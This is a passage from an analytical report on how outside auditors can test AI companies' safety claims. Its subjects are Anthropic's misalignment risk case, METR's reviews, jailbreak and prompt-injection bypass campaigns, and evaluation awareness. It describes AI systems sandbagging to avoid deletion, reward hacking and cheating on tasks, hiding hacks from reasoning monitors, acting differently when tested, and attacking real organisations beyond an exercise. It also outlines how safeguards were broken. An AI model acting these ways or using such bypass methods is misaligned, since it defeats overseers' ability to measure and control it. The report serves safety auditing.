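| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Whether the list of incidents is complete | How much harm similar behaviour could do |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Whether alignment tests catch models trained to misbehave | Whether natural misalignment would look the same |
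| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Whether tests find misbehaviour with a planted trigger | How many triggers nobody has thought of |
| 5. Harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | How often monitoring catches planted misbehaviour | Whether real misbehaviour would be as visible |
| 6. Harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Parts of the monitoring | Nearly everything else |
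| 7. Threat modelling is sufficient | Whether a critic can name a serious missing pathway | Whether the list is complete |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Whether an insider could plant a backdoor unnoticed | Whether anyone would want to |

Claim 5 is the easiest to turn into numbers. For harm that Anthropic could reverse, the reasoning has four steps. A misaligned model would probably make several attempts, some of them would happen where the company monitors, the monitoring would notice at least one, and staff would then stop the harm. If there are k attempts, a fraction m of them happen in monitored places, and monitoring catches a fraction d of those, the chance of noticing at least one is

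1 − (1 − m × d)ᵏ

Using invented figures, if a model makes ten attempts (k = 10), 80% of them are monitored (m = 0.8) and 30% of those monitored are caught (d = 0.3), the chance of noticing at least one is about 94%. With one attempt it is 24%. An auditor could measure m from the company's systems and d by planting misbehaviour, but could hardly measure k. The formula also assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of being noticed, whereas a monitor with a blind spot may miss all ten. For irreversible harm, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, one unnoticed attempt may be enough, and Anthropic treats those cases separately.

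Claim 3 rests on four arguments, drawn from experience with earlier models ("unlikely"), experiments with deliberately harmful training ("somewhat unlikely"), the way Anthropic trained these models ("somewhat unlikely"), and its alignment assessment, a set of tests for bad behaviour ("unlikely"). Anthropic combines these four conclusions into "very unlikely". That would be fair if the arguments were independent, but at least two of them depend on Claim 1. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if severe misalignment in them would have been noticed, and the alignment assessment is reassuring only if the current models can't fool it.

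Much of the rest of the section also depends on Claim 1. Throughout, Anthropic treats the absence of observed severe misalignment as evidence that there is little or none. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the tests detect misalignment, and Claim 1 is in effect a claim about that. If models can misbehave without leaving evidence, one would expect to observe no severe misalignment whether or not it exists.

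Verbal probabilities also make it hard to know when a result contradicts the whole argument. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" in Claim 3 to mean 1%, and "somewhat likely" in Claim 6 to mean a 60% chance of stopping the harm. The chance that this type of misalignment occurs and the harm isn't stopped is then 0.4%. Another reader takes the same words to mean 5% and 55%, and gets about 2.3%, more than five times as much. If an auditor somehow established that the true figure was 1%, she would have refuted the argument as the first reader understood it, but not as the second did.

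Anthropic states four limitations of its case. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, may be more common than Anthropic believes. Some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects. Sudden change with scale would undermine the argument from earlier models, and any of the other three could cause Anthropic's tests to miss the problems they are meant to detect.

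### METR's two reviews

On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the "low" rating was right, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

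The reason risk is low affects whether the agreement will hold for later models. Working safeguards may keep risk low as models improve, but lack of ability becomes a weaker reason with each more capable model, and Anthropic has released several since July.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the assessment methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This bears directly on Claim 5, but the reviewers could only lower their opinion of the monitoring because they had no stated detection rate to check against the examples.

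The November 5 review covered a different section, on the risk that AI will speed up research to a dangerous degree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says it is "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The two findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high.

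Anthropic set a numerical threshold here, a doubling of the rate of AI progress compared with the time before AI assistance. Its public report described a significant speed-up from AI but put it below that threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the version that METR read was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

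Along with this review, METR published its own estimate for October, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but Brinsa gives the main figures that remained. Most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though neither 1.3 times nor three times would have surprised them. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

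A threshold of two lies inside all of these ranges, so we cannot tell from them alone whether Anthropic crossed it. The comparison also depends on the baseline and on how much of the acceleration one attributes to AI. METR's baseline starts in 2024, when AI was already helping with some research, whereas the threshold refers to progress before AI assistance. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October. If the overall rate had exactly doubled, AI's share would have raised it to 1.8 times the baseline, which is below the threshold.

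The tests behind such a claim can also become less useful as models improve. Webull carried a report that Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment of automated research because its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate". When models score near the top of a test, the test no longer measures further improvement, so a claim it could once have refuted becomes harder to check.

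### Should evidence come before verification?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published on September 25, before either review appeared, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, regards both as valuable roles for outside groups, but thinks companies' statements about losing control of AI are currently too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly.

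She argues that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or has merely taught it to do well on the benchmark. It is also hard to estimate an upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI systems will suddenly begin to improve themselves much faster. If she is right, a company could not fix its claims just by adding numbers, since it would have no sound basis for choosing them.

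Cotra wants outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence. They would work like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk and testing them in many ways, and would publish as much of the underlying evidence as they could. Her example is METR's investigation of an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. She thinks a careful reader of that investigation can interpret the incident about as well as she can. Publication would let companies copy one another's safety methods and learn whether they work. Outside scientists could also judge how well an evaluator had done its job, which they can't do if the evaluator reports only that risk is low.

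In its October review, METR could not verify or disprove the company's risk rating, so it gave its own best guess, for reasons that differed from the company's. Auditing a vague rating can also mislead readers. In May, METR (2026) rejected Anthropic's February argument about automated research but still agreed that the risk was "very low", partly because of evidence that had appeared since February. Someone who read only that METR agreed would think Anthropic's argument had passed.

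The case for auditing now is that review can expose errors and improve claims even when they are too vague to refute. METR's review found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. METR also objected that the argument concentrated on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it. In August Anthropic published an updated threshold, based on a doubling of progress, that covers this missing case, though METR's criticism may not have caused the change. METR's review of the August report then showed readers that the public wording had been more confident than the private estimate.

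Anthropic (2025) edited its pilot risk report in response to comments from METR and an internal stress-testing team. However, Anthropic's planned revisions to the February report did not change METR's verdict.

Even preparing material for an outsider can turn up evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases where Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. Claim 2 of the Risk Report, on known misalignment, depends on how complete such searches are.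 METR's request revealed that the first search was incomplete without anyone having to define "low" precisely.

This episode also fits Cotra's proposal, since the help came from new evidence rather than a verdict on the rating. The disagreement is mostly about what outside groups should do first with limited staff. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wants companies both to disclose more about their progress and incidents and to meet minimum standards for their safety frameworks, with independent assessors checking that they do. A minimum standard is easier to check than a level of risk, if someone can say what the standard should be. Cotra doubts that anyone knows enough yet to write good standards.

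She also objects that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. An auditor who checks only what a company claims will miss whatever it left out. More precise wording would not solve this problem and could leave out even more, as the narrow version of the misuse claim does.

METR could say more about automated research than about misalignment, partly because Anthropic had committed to a figure only for the first. That figure, a factor of two, proved hard to measure, but METR could compare it with the evidence and report that the company had plausibly exceeded it. Anthropic gave no such figure for "low" misalignment risk, so even the examples of weak monitoring could not show that the rating was wrong.

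## Attack tests of AI safeguards and capability limits

An attack can also refute some claims about AI, such as the claim that safeguards stop a certain kind of attacker or that a model cannot do a certain task. As in privacy audits, the value of a failed attack depends on the testers' effort and skill.

### Twelve published defences

Researchers who propose a defence for language models usually report how often attacks get past it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 such defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team's own attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

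The original tests were mostly static. They used a fixed list of prompts that had worked on earlier models, or ran a general-purpose attack program with little computing power. An adaptive attacker studies the particular defence and changes the attack until it works. Nasr and colleagues tried several automated adaptive attacks and held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

Some of the defences target jailbreaks. Others target prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. These are some of the results:

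| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text with a separate model | 71% |
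| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76% |

The rates are not comparable between defences because the tasks differed. But for the first two defences, Nasr and colleagues also ran the fixed attacks that came with the same set of tasks. These succeeded as little as 1% of the time, so an auditor who ran only those attacks would have reported a strong defence.

Automated attacks also missed weaknesses that people found. Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 69% of a selection of scenarios, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The researchers conclude that the most a test can do in a defence's favour is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

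### Thousands of hours against one safeguard

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers have been tested much more than most published defences. They are separate models that monitor prompts and answers and block harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced them mainly as a defence against universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. A novice trying to make a weapon would need answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one is much less useful.

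Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people actively took part over two months and that nobody succeeded. Sharma and colleagues traced one apparent success to a programming error that let the system briefly keep sending text after a classifier had flagged it.

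In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a method Anthropic judged universal. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

One campaign found no universal jailbreak and the other found one, but this is weak evidence that the second system was weaker. Sharma and colleagues put the effort in the first campaign at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Suppose that both systems were equally strong and that testers find a universal jailbreak once in every 3,700 hours on average. The chance of finding none in 4,720 hours is then

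e^(−4,720/3,700) ≈ 28%

So one of two equally strong safeguards could easily have passed while the other failed. On the same assumptions, one jailbreak in 3,700 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of anywhere from about 660 to 146,000 hours per jailbreak. Even this range assumes that success was equally likely in every hour, which it probably wasn't. Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days of the demonstration, and all four successes came in the last two.

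Further testing found two broad kinds of attack that still worked on the classifiers, and Anthropic built a successor. Testers made 198,000 attempts on it over 1,700 hours and found one high-risk flaw but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic reports this as 0.005 flaws per thousand queries. Since attackers can reuse such a flaw, the hours spent finding it are more informative than the rate per query. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) states that these hours are approximate because participants reported their own development time.

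Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had a similar record at launch. SecurityWeek reported more than 1,000 hours of bug-bounty testing without a universal jailbreak, and Quartz (2026) reported thousands of hours of testing by the US and British governments and other outside groups with the same result. Anthropic had to shut the model down within days. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards, and the US Commerce Department responded with export controls, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026).

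VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic argued the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow, non-universal jailbreak. If that is right, the bypass did not refute the launch claim, which ruled out only universal jailbreaks. The government evidently cared about a wider class of failures. Anthropic then proposed a jailbreak severity scale, since developers and governments had no agreed way to describe severity. It also restored the model with a new classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to exploit the weakness. That figure covers one known method, so it does not show how well the classifier would work against an adaptive attacker.

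### How much effort a break takes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has attacked. Pass-or-fail results would therefore make all of those systems look equally bad. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares how long an expert needed to get past the biological misuse safeguards of two models released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method.

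This measure shows who could plausibly break a safeguard. Many people can spend 10 minutes trying a known trick, but far fewer have the skill to invent a new one. UK AISI expects a novice would need much longer than seven hours. A developer can also include the measure in its claim, as in the earlier example of an untrained person with ten hours and $500.

The effort testers need to break a safeguard gives a one-sided bound, like the lower bound on ε. If a tester breaks it in seven hours, someone with that skill needs at most seven hours. A better method might take one hour, and no test can rule that out.

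The figure also depends on whose effort it includes. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers for about $330 a run. Developing the attack took months of expert work, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with UK AISI's help. But anyone who obtained a working copy would pay only for the runs. UK AISI withheld some details to make copying harder.

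A jailbreak can also make a model's answers worse. Anthropic found that some of the methods that worked on the first classifiers reduced the model's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to as low as 32%. Other methods reduced performance less, so testers need to report how useful the answers were as well as how long it took to break the safeguards.

Progress on safeguards has been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a UK AISI red-teamer, reports that breaking one model's safeguards on biological misuse took about five hours. UK AISI found that jailbreaks for other subjects were often much easier to find, because companies had put less work into preventing them. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

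OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks before releasing the model in July 2026. According to the security company Penligent, UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. These times are not directly comparable, because an hour of automated search and an hour of expert work are very different amounts of effort. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks reported to it, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

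In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, based partly on retesting the new model against earlier jailbreaks. OpenAI also ran new rounds of automated attacks, which are better evidence because the retests used a fixed set of attacks.

### Whether the attackers are too strong

Real attackers rarely have the advantages that testers do. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections during testing. A developer could fairly object that safeguards that fail under these conditions may still stop every real attacker.

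Privacy researchers argue that a worst-case guarantee has to hold even against unrealistically strong attackers. Nasr and colleagues apply the same standard to AI defences. They assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that they measure the strength of the defence rather than the limitations of one attacker. Their attack on the MELON defence succeeded 95% of the time with knowledge of the design and still succeeded 76% of the time without it.

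But this answer applies only if the developer has claimed protection against such attackers. As UK AISI acknowledges, Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled people with less time and fewer queries. An attack that took experts months to develop does not refute the claim that the classifiers resist those people, but it does show how much that claim depends on experts keeping their methods secret.

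Testers also lack some advantages that real attackers have. The public demonstration of Anthropic's classifiers ended after a week, just as people were beginning to succeed, whereas a criminal has no deadline. In other ways the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

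### Test scores as floors on capability

In July, OpenAI judged that its GPT-5.6 models fell short of "Critical", its highest risk level, in cybersecurity. In tests, the models had failed to carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. These results establish only a minimum for what the models can do, so the judgment that their maximum capability is below Critical holds only if nobody could get substantially more out of them than the testers did.

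Elicitation can make a large difference to the score. Testers usually run a model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and lets it work through a task in steps. UK AISI compared scaffolds on a public set of software engineering problems. In late 2024, when the difference was largest, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold. Historically, a new model with a minimal scaffold has not matched the previous generation's best combination of model and scaffold. An auditor using a basic scaffold could therefore underestimate a model by more than a generation. The difference has narrowed recently, though UK AISI can't tell whether that will last.

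In its cybersecurity tests, UK AISI spent two weeks improving one model's instructions and tools. The success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved setup could also reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text processing the old one needed, so a tester on a fixed budget would accomplish more with it.

Sometimes a few sentences of prompting are enough to reveal a capability that earlier runs missed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview was asked to improve the known attacks on weakened versions of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its type. In the first runs, the model declared the task impossible and found nothing. A researcher then told it that models tend to assume such problems are unsolvable and need a lot of prompting, and the model redesigned its setup to look for new ideas. After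 several more messages urging it not to settle for easy targets, it found an attack on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds of encryption that was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. If a tester had stopped after the first runs, the result would have looked like evidence that the task was beyond the model's capabilities.

Evaluators need further evidence to get from a lower bound on a model's abilities to an upper bound. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, it asked OpenAI to confirm that testers had not missed any useful tools or elicitation methods and that the model was not especially likely to hide its abilities. METR also compared other benchmarks and projected the recent trend six months ahead to get an upper estimate. These steps are reasonable, but the upper bound then depends partly on OpenAI's answers being accurate and on the trend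 continuing.

These judgments become harder as models approach a threshold. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then fits a curve to the model's results to estimate its chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

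GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
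| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

None of these ways of handling cheating solves the problem, because testers don't learn whether a model that cheats on a task could have completed it honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, and counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data on several of the long tasks, which matter most for measuring a capable model. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take an expert 16 hours or more, The Decoder reported, so a few results can change the curve substantially.

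The 11.3-hour estimate is the most defensible lower bound because it gives no credit for cheating, but it is of little use as an upper bound. METR regarded none of the three figures as robust, but still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. In July, UK AISI also reported cheating in all of its cybersecurity capability evaluations. A model may also underperform deliberately, which would make even an honest-looking failure hard to interpret.

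### Why a pass needs a date

HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. An international team, including researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research centre CWI, designed it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It was a candidate for a US standard and survived two rounds of review over two years by experts who were trying to break it.

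In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher supervising it was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on project management. Several copies of the model worked together. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another made it work.

Cryptographers already measure a method's strength by the effort the best known attack requires. For the smallest version of HAWK, that effort fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended, which removes much of HAWK's appeal.

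HAWK was the same before and after the attack. The reviewers had correctly reported that they could not break it, but their result went out of date when a stronger attacker appeared. Test results for an AI safeguard can go out of date in the same way, as can a measured capability ceiling when someone builds a better scaffold. The model under test may itself make future attackers stronger, since people can use it to look for weaknesses in other systems. OpenAI plans to keep running automated attacks on GPT-5.6 for as long as it is in use. An outside auditor who tests a system only once can at least record the date and her tools, so that readers know when a newer model has made the test worth repeating.

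## Models that behave differently when tested

A privacy auditor can assume that the audit does not change how the program behaves. DP-SGD clips gradients and adds noise in the same way whether or not the model will be audited, so the auditor's runs are a fair sample of all runs. An AI model's behavior, however, depends on its instructions, and these often make it obvious that they come from a tester, so its behavior in tests may not represent its behavior in ordinary use.

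If a model behaves differently when tested, its failure rate under test, p, can differ from its failure rate in use, q. The rule of three uses trials without failures to put an upper limit on p, but it puts no limit on q. A model that never fails under test and always fails in use would pass every trial, whether auditors ran 300 or 300 million.

The auditor needs some connection between p and q, and the definition of differential privacy provides one. Call everything the model can see a situation. Suppose that the probability of any set of situations in use is at most e^ε times its probability in tests, plus δ. A model can react only to what it sees, so for every model

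q ≤ e^ε · p + δ

The same inequality limits membership inference, but here the model is the attacker and classifies conversations as tests or real use. If tests closely resemble real use, ε is small, and a low failure rate in tests implies a low failure rate in real use.

### How well models recognise tests

Williams and colleagues measured how different tests look from real use. They gave transcripts to separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test. They also checked how often the model in the transcript had mentioned an alignment test in its written reasoning. In the table, "scheming" means pursuing hidden aims, and "reward hacking" means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

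| Source of transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% |
| Private question-answering test | 98.89% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 classified 94.62% of the real conversations as real, but only 1.11% of the conversations from the question-answering test. A model that misbehaved only in conversations it classified as real could therefore fail about 85 times as often in use as in that test. For the scheming tests the ratio is over 9,000, so even 10,000 trials without a failure would not set an upper limit on such a model's failure rate in use.

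These figures measure what the model can recognise when asked. It may not notice unprompted, and in the scheming tests its reasoning mentioned an alignment test only about a quarter of the time. More recent models seem to mention the possibility much more often. In a UK AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

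Suppose a model behaves well whenever it considers that it might be being tested. If it does so in 96% of trials, only 400 of 10,000 clean trials are evidence about its behaviour in use, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.75%. The true limit could be lower, because a model may consider the possibility without believing it, or higher, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* cites a case in which Anthropic's Mythos model acted on its awareness of being tested without any sign of this in its written reasoning.

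### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this evaluation invariance, and Anthropic asks for it in its constitution for Claude. If a model had this property, p and q would be equal in otherwise similar situations, however often it noticed the tests.

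Anthropic's reviewers examined Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal activations, and an AI judge scored the results. The judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But as cheema objects, the system card gives little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made, or by how much.

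An experiment can measure this by changing the awareness and leaving everything else alone. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a passage describing how Anthropic did this with one Claude model. When Anthropic suppressed an internal representation that distinguishes tests from conversations, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, to a rate above the normal rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but below Sonnet 4.5's. Random changes to the activations had much smaller effects, so the increase probably didn't come from general damage to the model. Only someone with access to a model's internals can run this experiment, which is one reason Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes black-box tests for deception as increasingly inadequate.

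Testers can also tell a model that someone is watching and see what changes. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them about a monitor. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a harsher test, in which OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry exam that came with a hidden note saying high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then deliberately handed in a failing set. Such deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging, would make a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities too low.

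A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make a safety method look better than it is. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint project with OpenAI, trained o3 to avoid covert actions, and the rate of these actions in tests fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. During the training, the share of runs in which o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, and the researchers think this awareness probably caused part of the improvement. Even if all the extra runs would otherwise have included a covert action, they would account for only 2.2 points of the 12.6-point drop, though awareness that o3 did not write down could account for more.

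### When a model thinks nothing is real

Models can also behave worse when tested. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

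In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that its targets were simulated is therefore a doubtful explanation of its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model describes the setting as simulated in its reasoning.

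Others have suggested that this is a wider pattern. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* cites work by Rajamanoharan and Nanda titled *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*. A test can therefore overstate a model's failure rate as well as understate it, and an auditor who knows only how often the model noticed the test can't correct the result.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the evaluation explains the improvement. The models should also behave better in use if the cause was training, but they may not if it was awareness of the evaluation.

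### Written reasoning as evidence

Much of this research relies on reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before they answer. An auditor who reads those thoughts can sometimes see that a model suspects a test or intends to cheat. But training can weaken this evidence, as Google found when a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

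Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an analysis of a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, features of the model's solutions that are typical of reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking in its reasoning became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

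Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and, in line with the 26% rise, 126 at the end. A monitor that caught every hack the model mentioned would have found 89 at the start and 80 at the end. An audit relying on it would have reported a fall of about 10% when the true number had risen by 26%. The share of hacks it caught would have dropped from 89% to 64%, even though the monitor itself had not changed.

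Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, so the penalty was probably the cause. OpenAI had seen the same danger in March 2025. *CoT Monitoring* reports that adding a reasoning monitor to the training reward improved models at first, but under stronger training pressure they kept hacking and stopped mentioning it.

Written reasoning also becomes less informative when models don't need it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. One of its measures is how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes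 for the previous best model.

### Making tests look like use

An evaluator can also try to make tests that a model won't recognise as tests. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a chosen user message and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 judged 5.12% of these simulated conversations to be tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for real ones.

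Agents are harder to simulate because they use tools, and an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. OpenAI had another model invent the tools' responses. When a GPT-5.4 judge saw a real run and a simulated one side by side, it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the simulator the original conversation, the matching code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

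Souly, Kirk and colleagues built a similar simulation for UK AISI to test whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. Their *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports no confirmed sabotage, and the models were close to chance at telling the simulated runs from real ones. UK AISI later found no spontaneous sabotage by Claude Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7 either, but would not rule out that awareness of the evaluation had changed their behaviour.

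That caution is reasonable, because a judge's failure to tell a simulation from real use is a failed attack. It gives a lower bound near zero for ε in the inequality above, but a better judge might find a difference. The model under test may be a better judge, especially if it is newer than the judge that checked the simulation.

OpenAI could compare its forecasts of misbehaviour with the actual rates after release, and most were within a factor of two to five. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the software that ran the simulation and the software that ran the product. A model's behaviour can therefore differ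 between testing and use even when the model has not detected the test.

### Planting flaws to measure power

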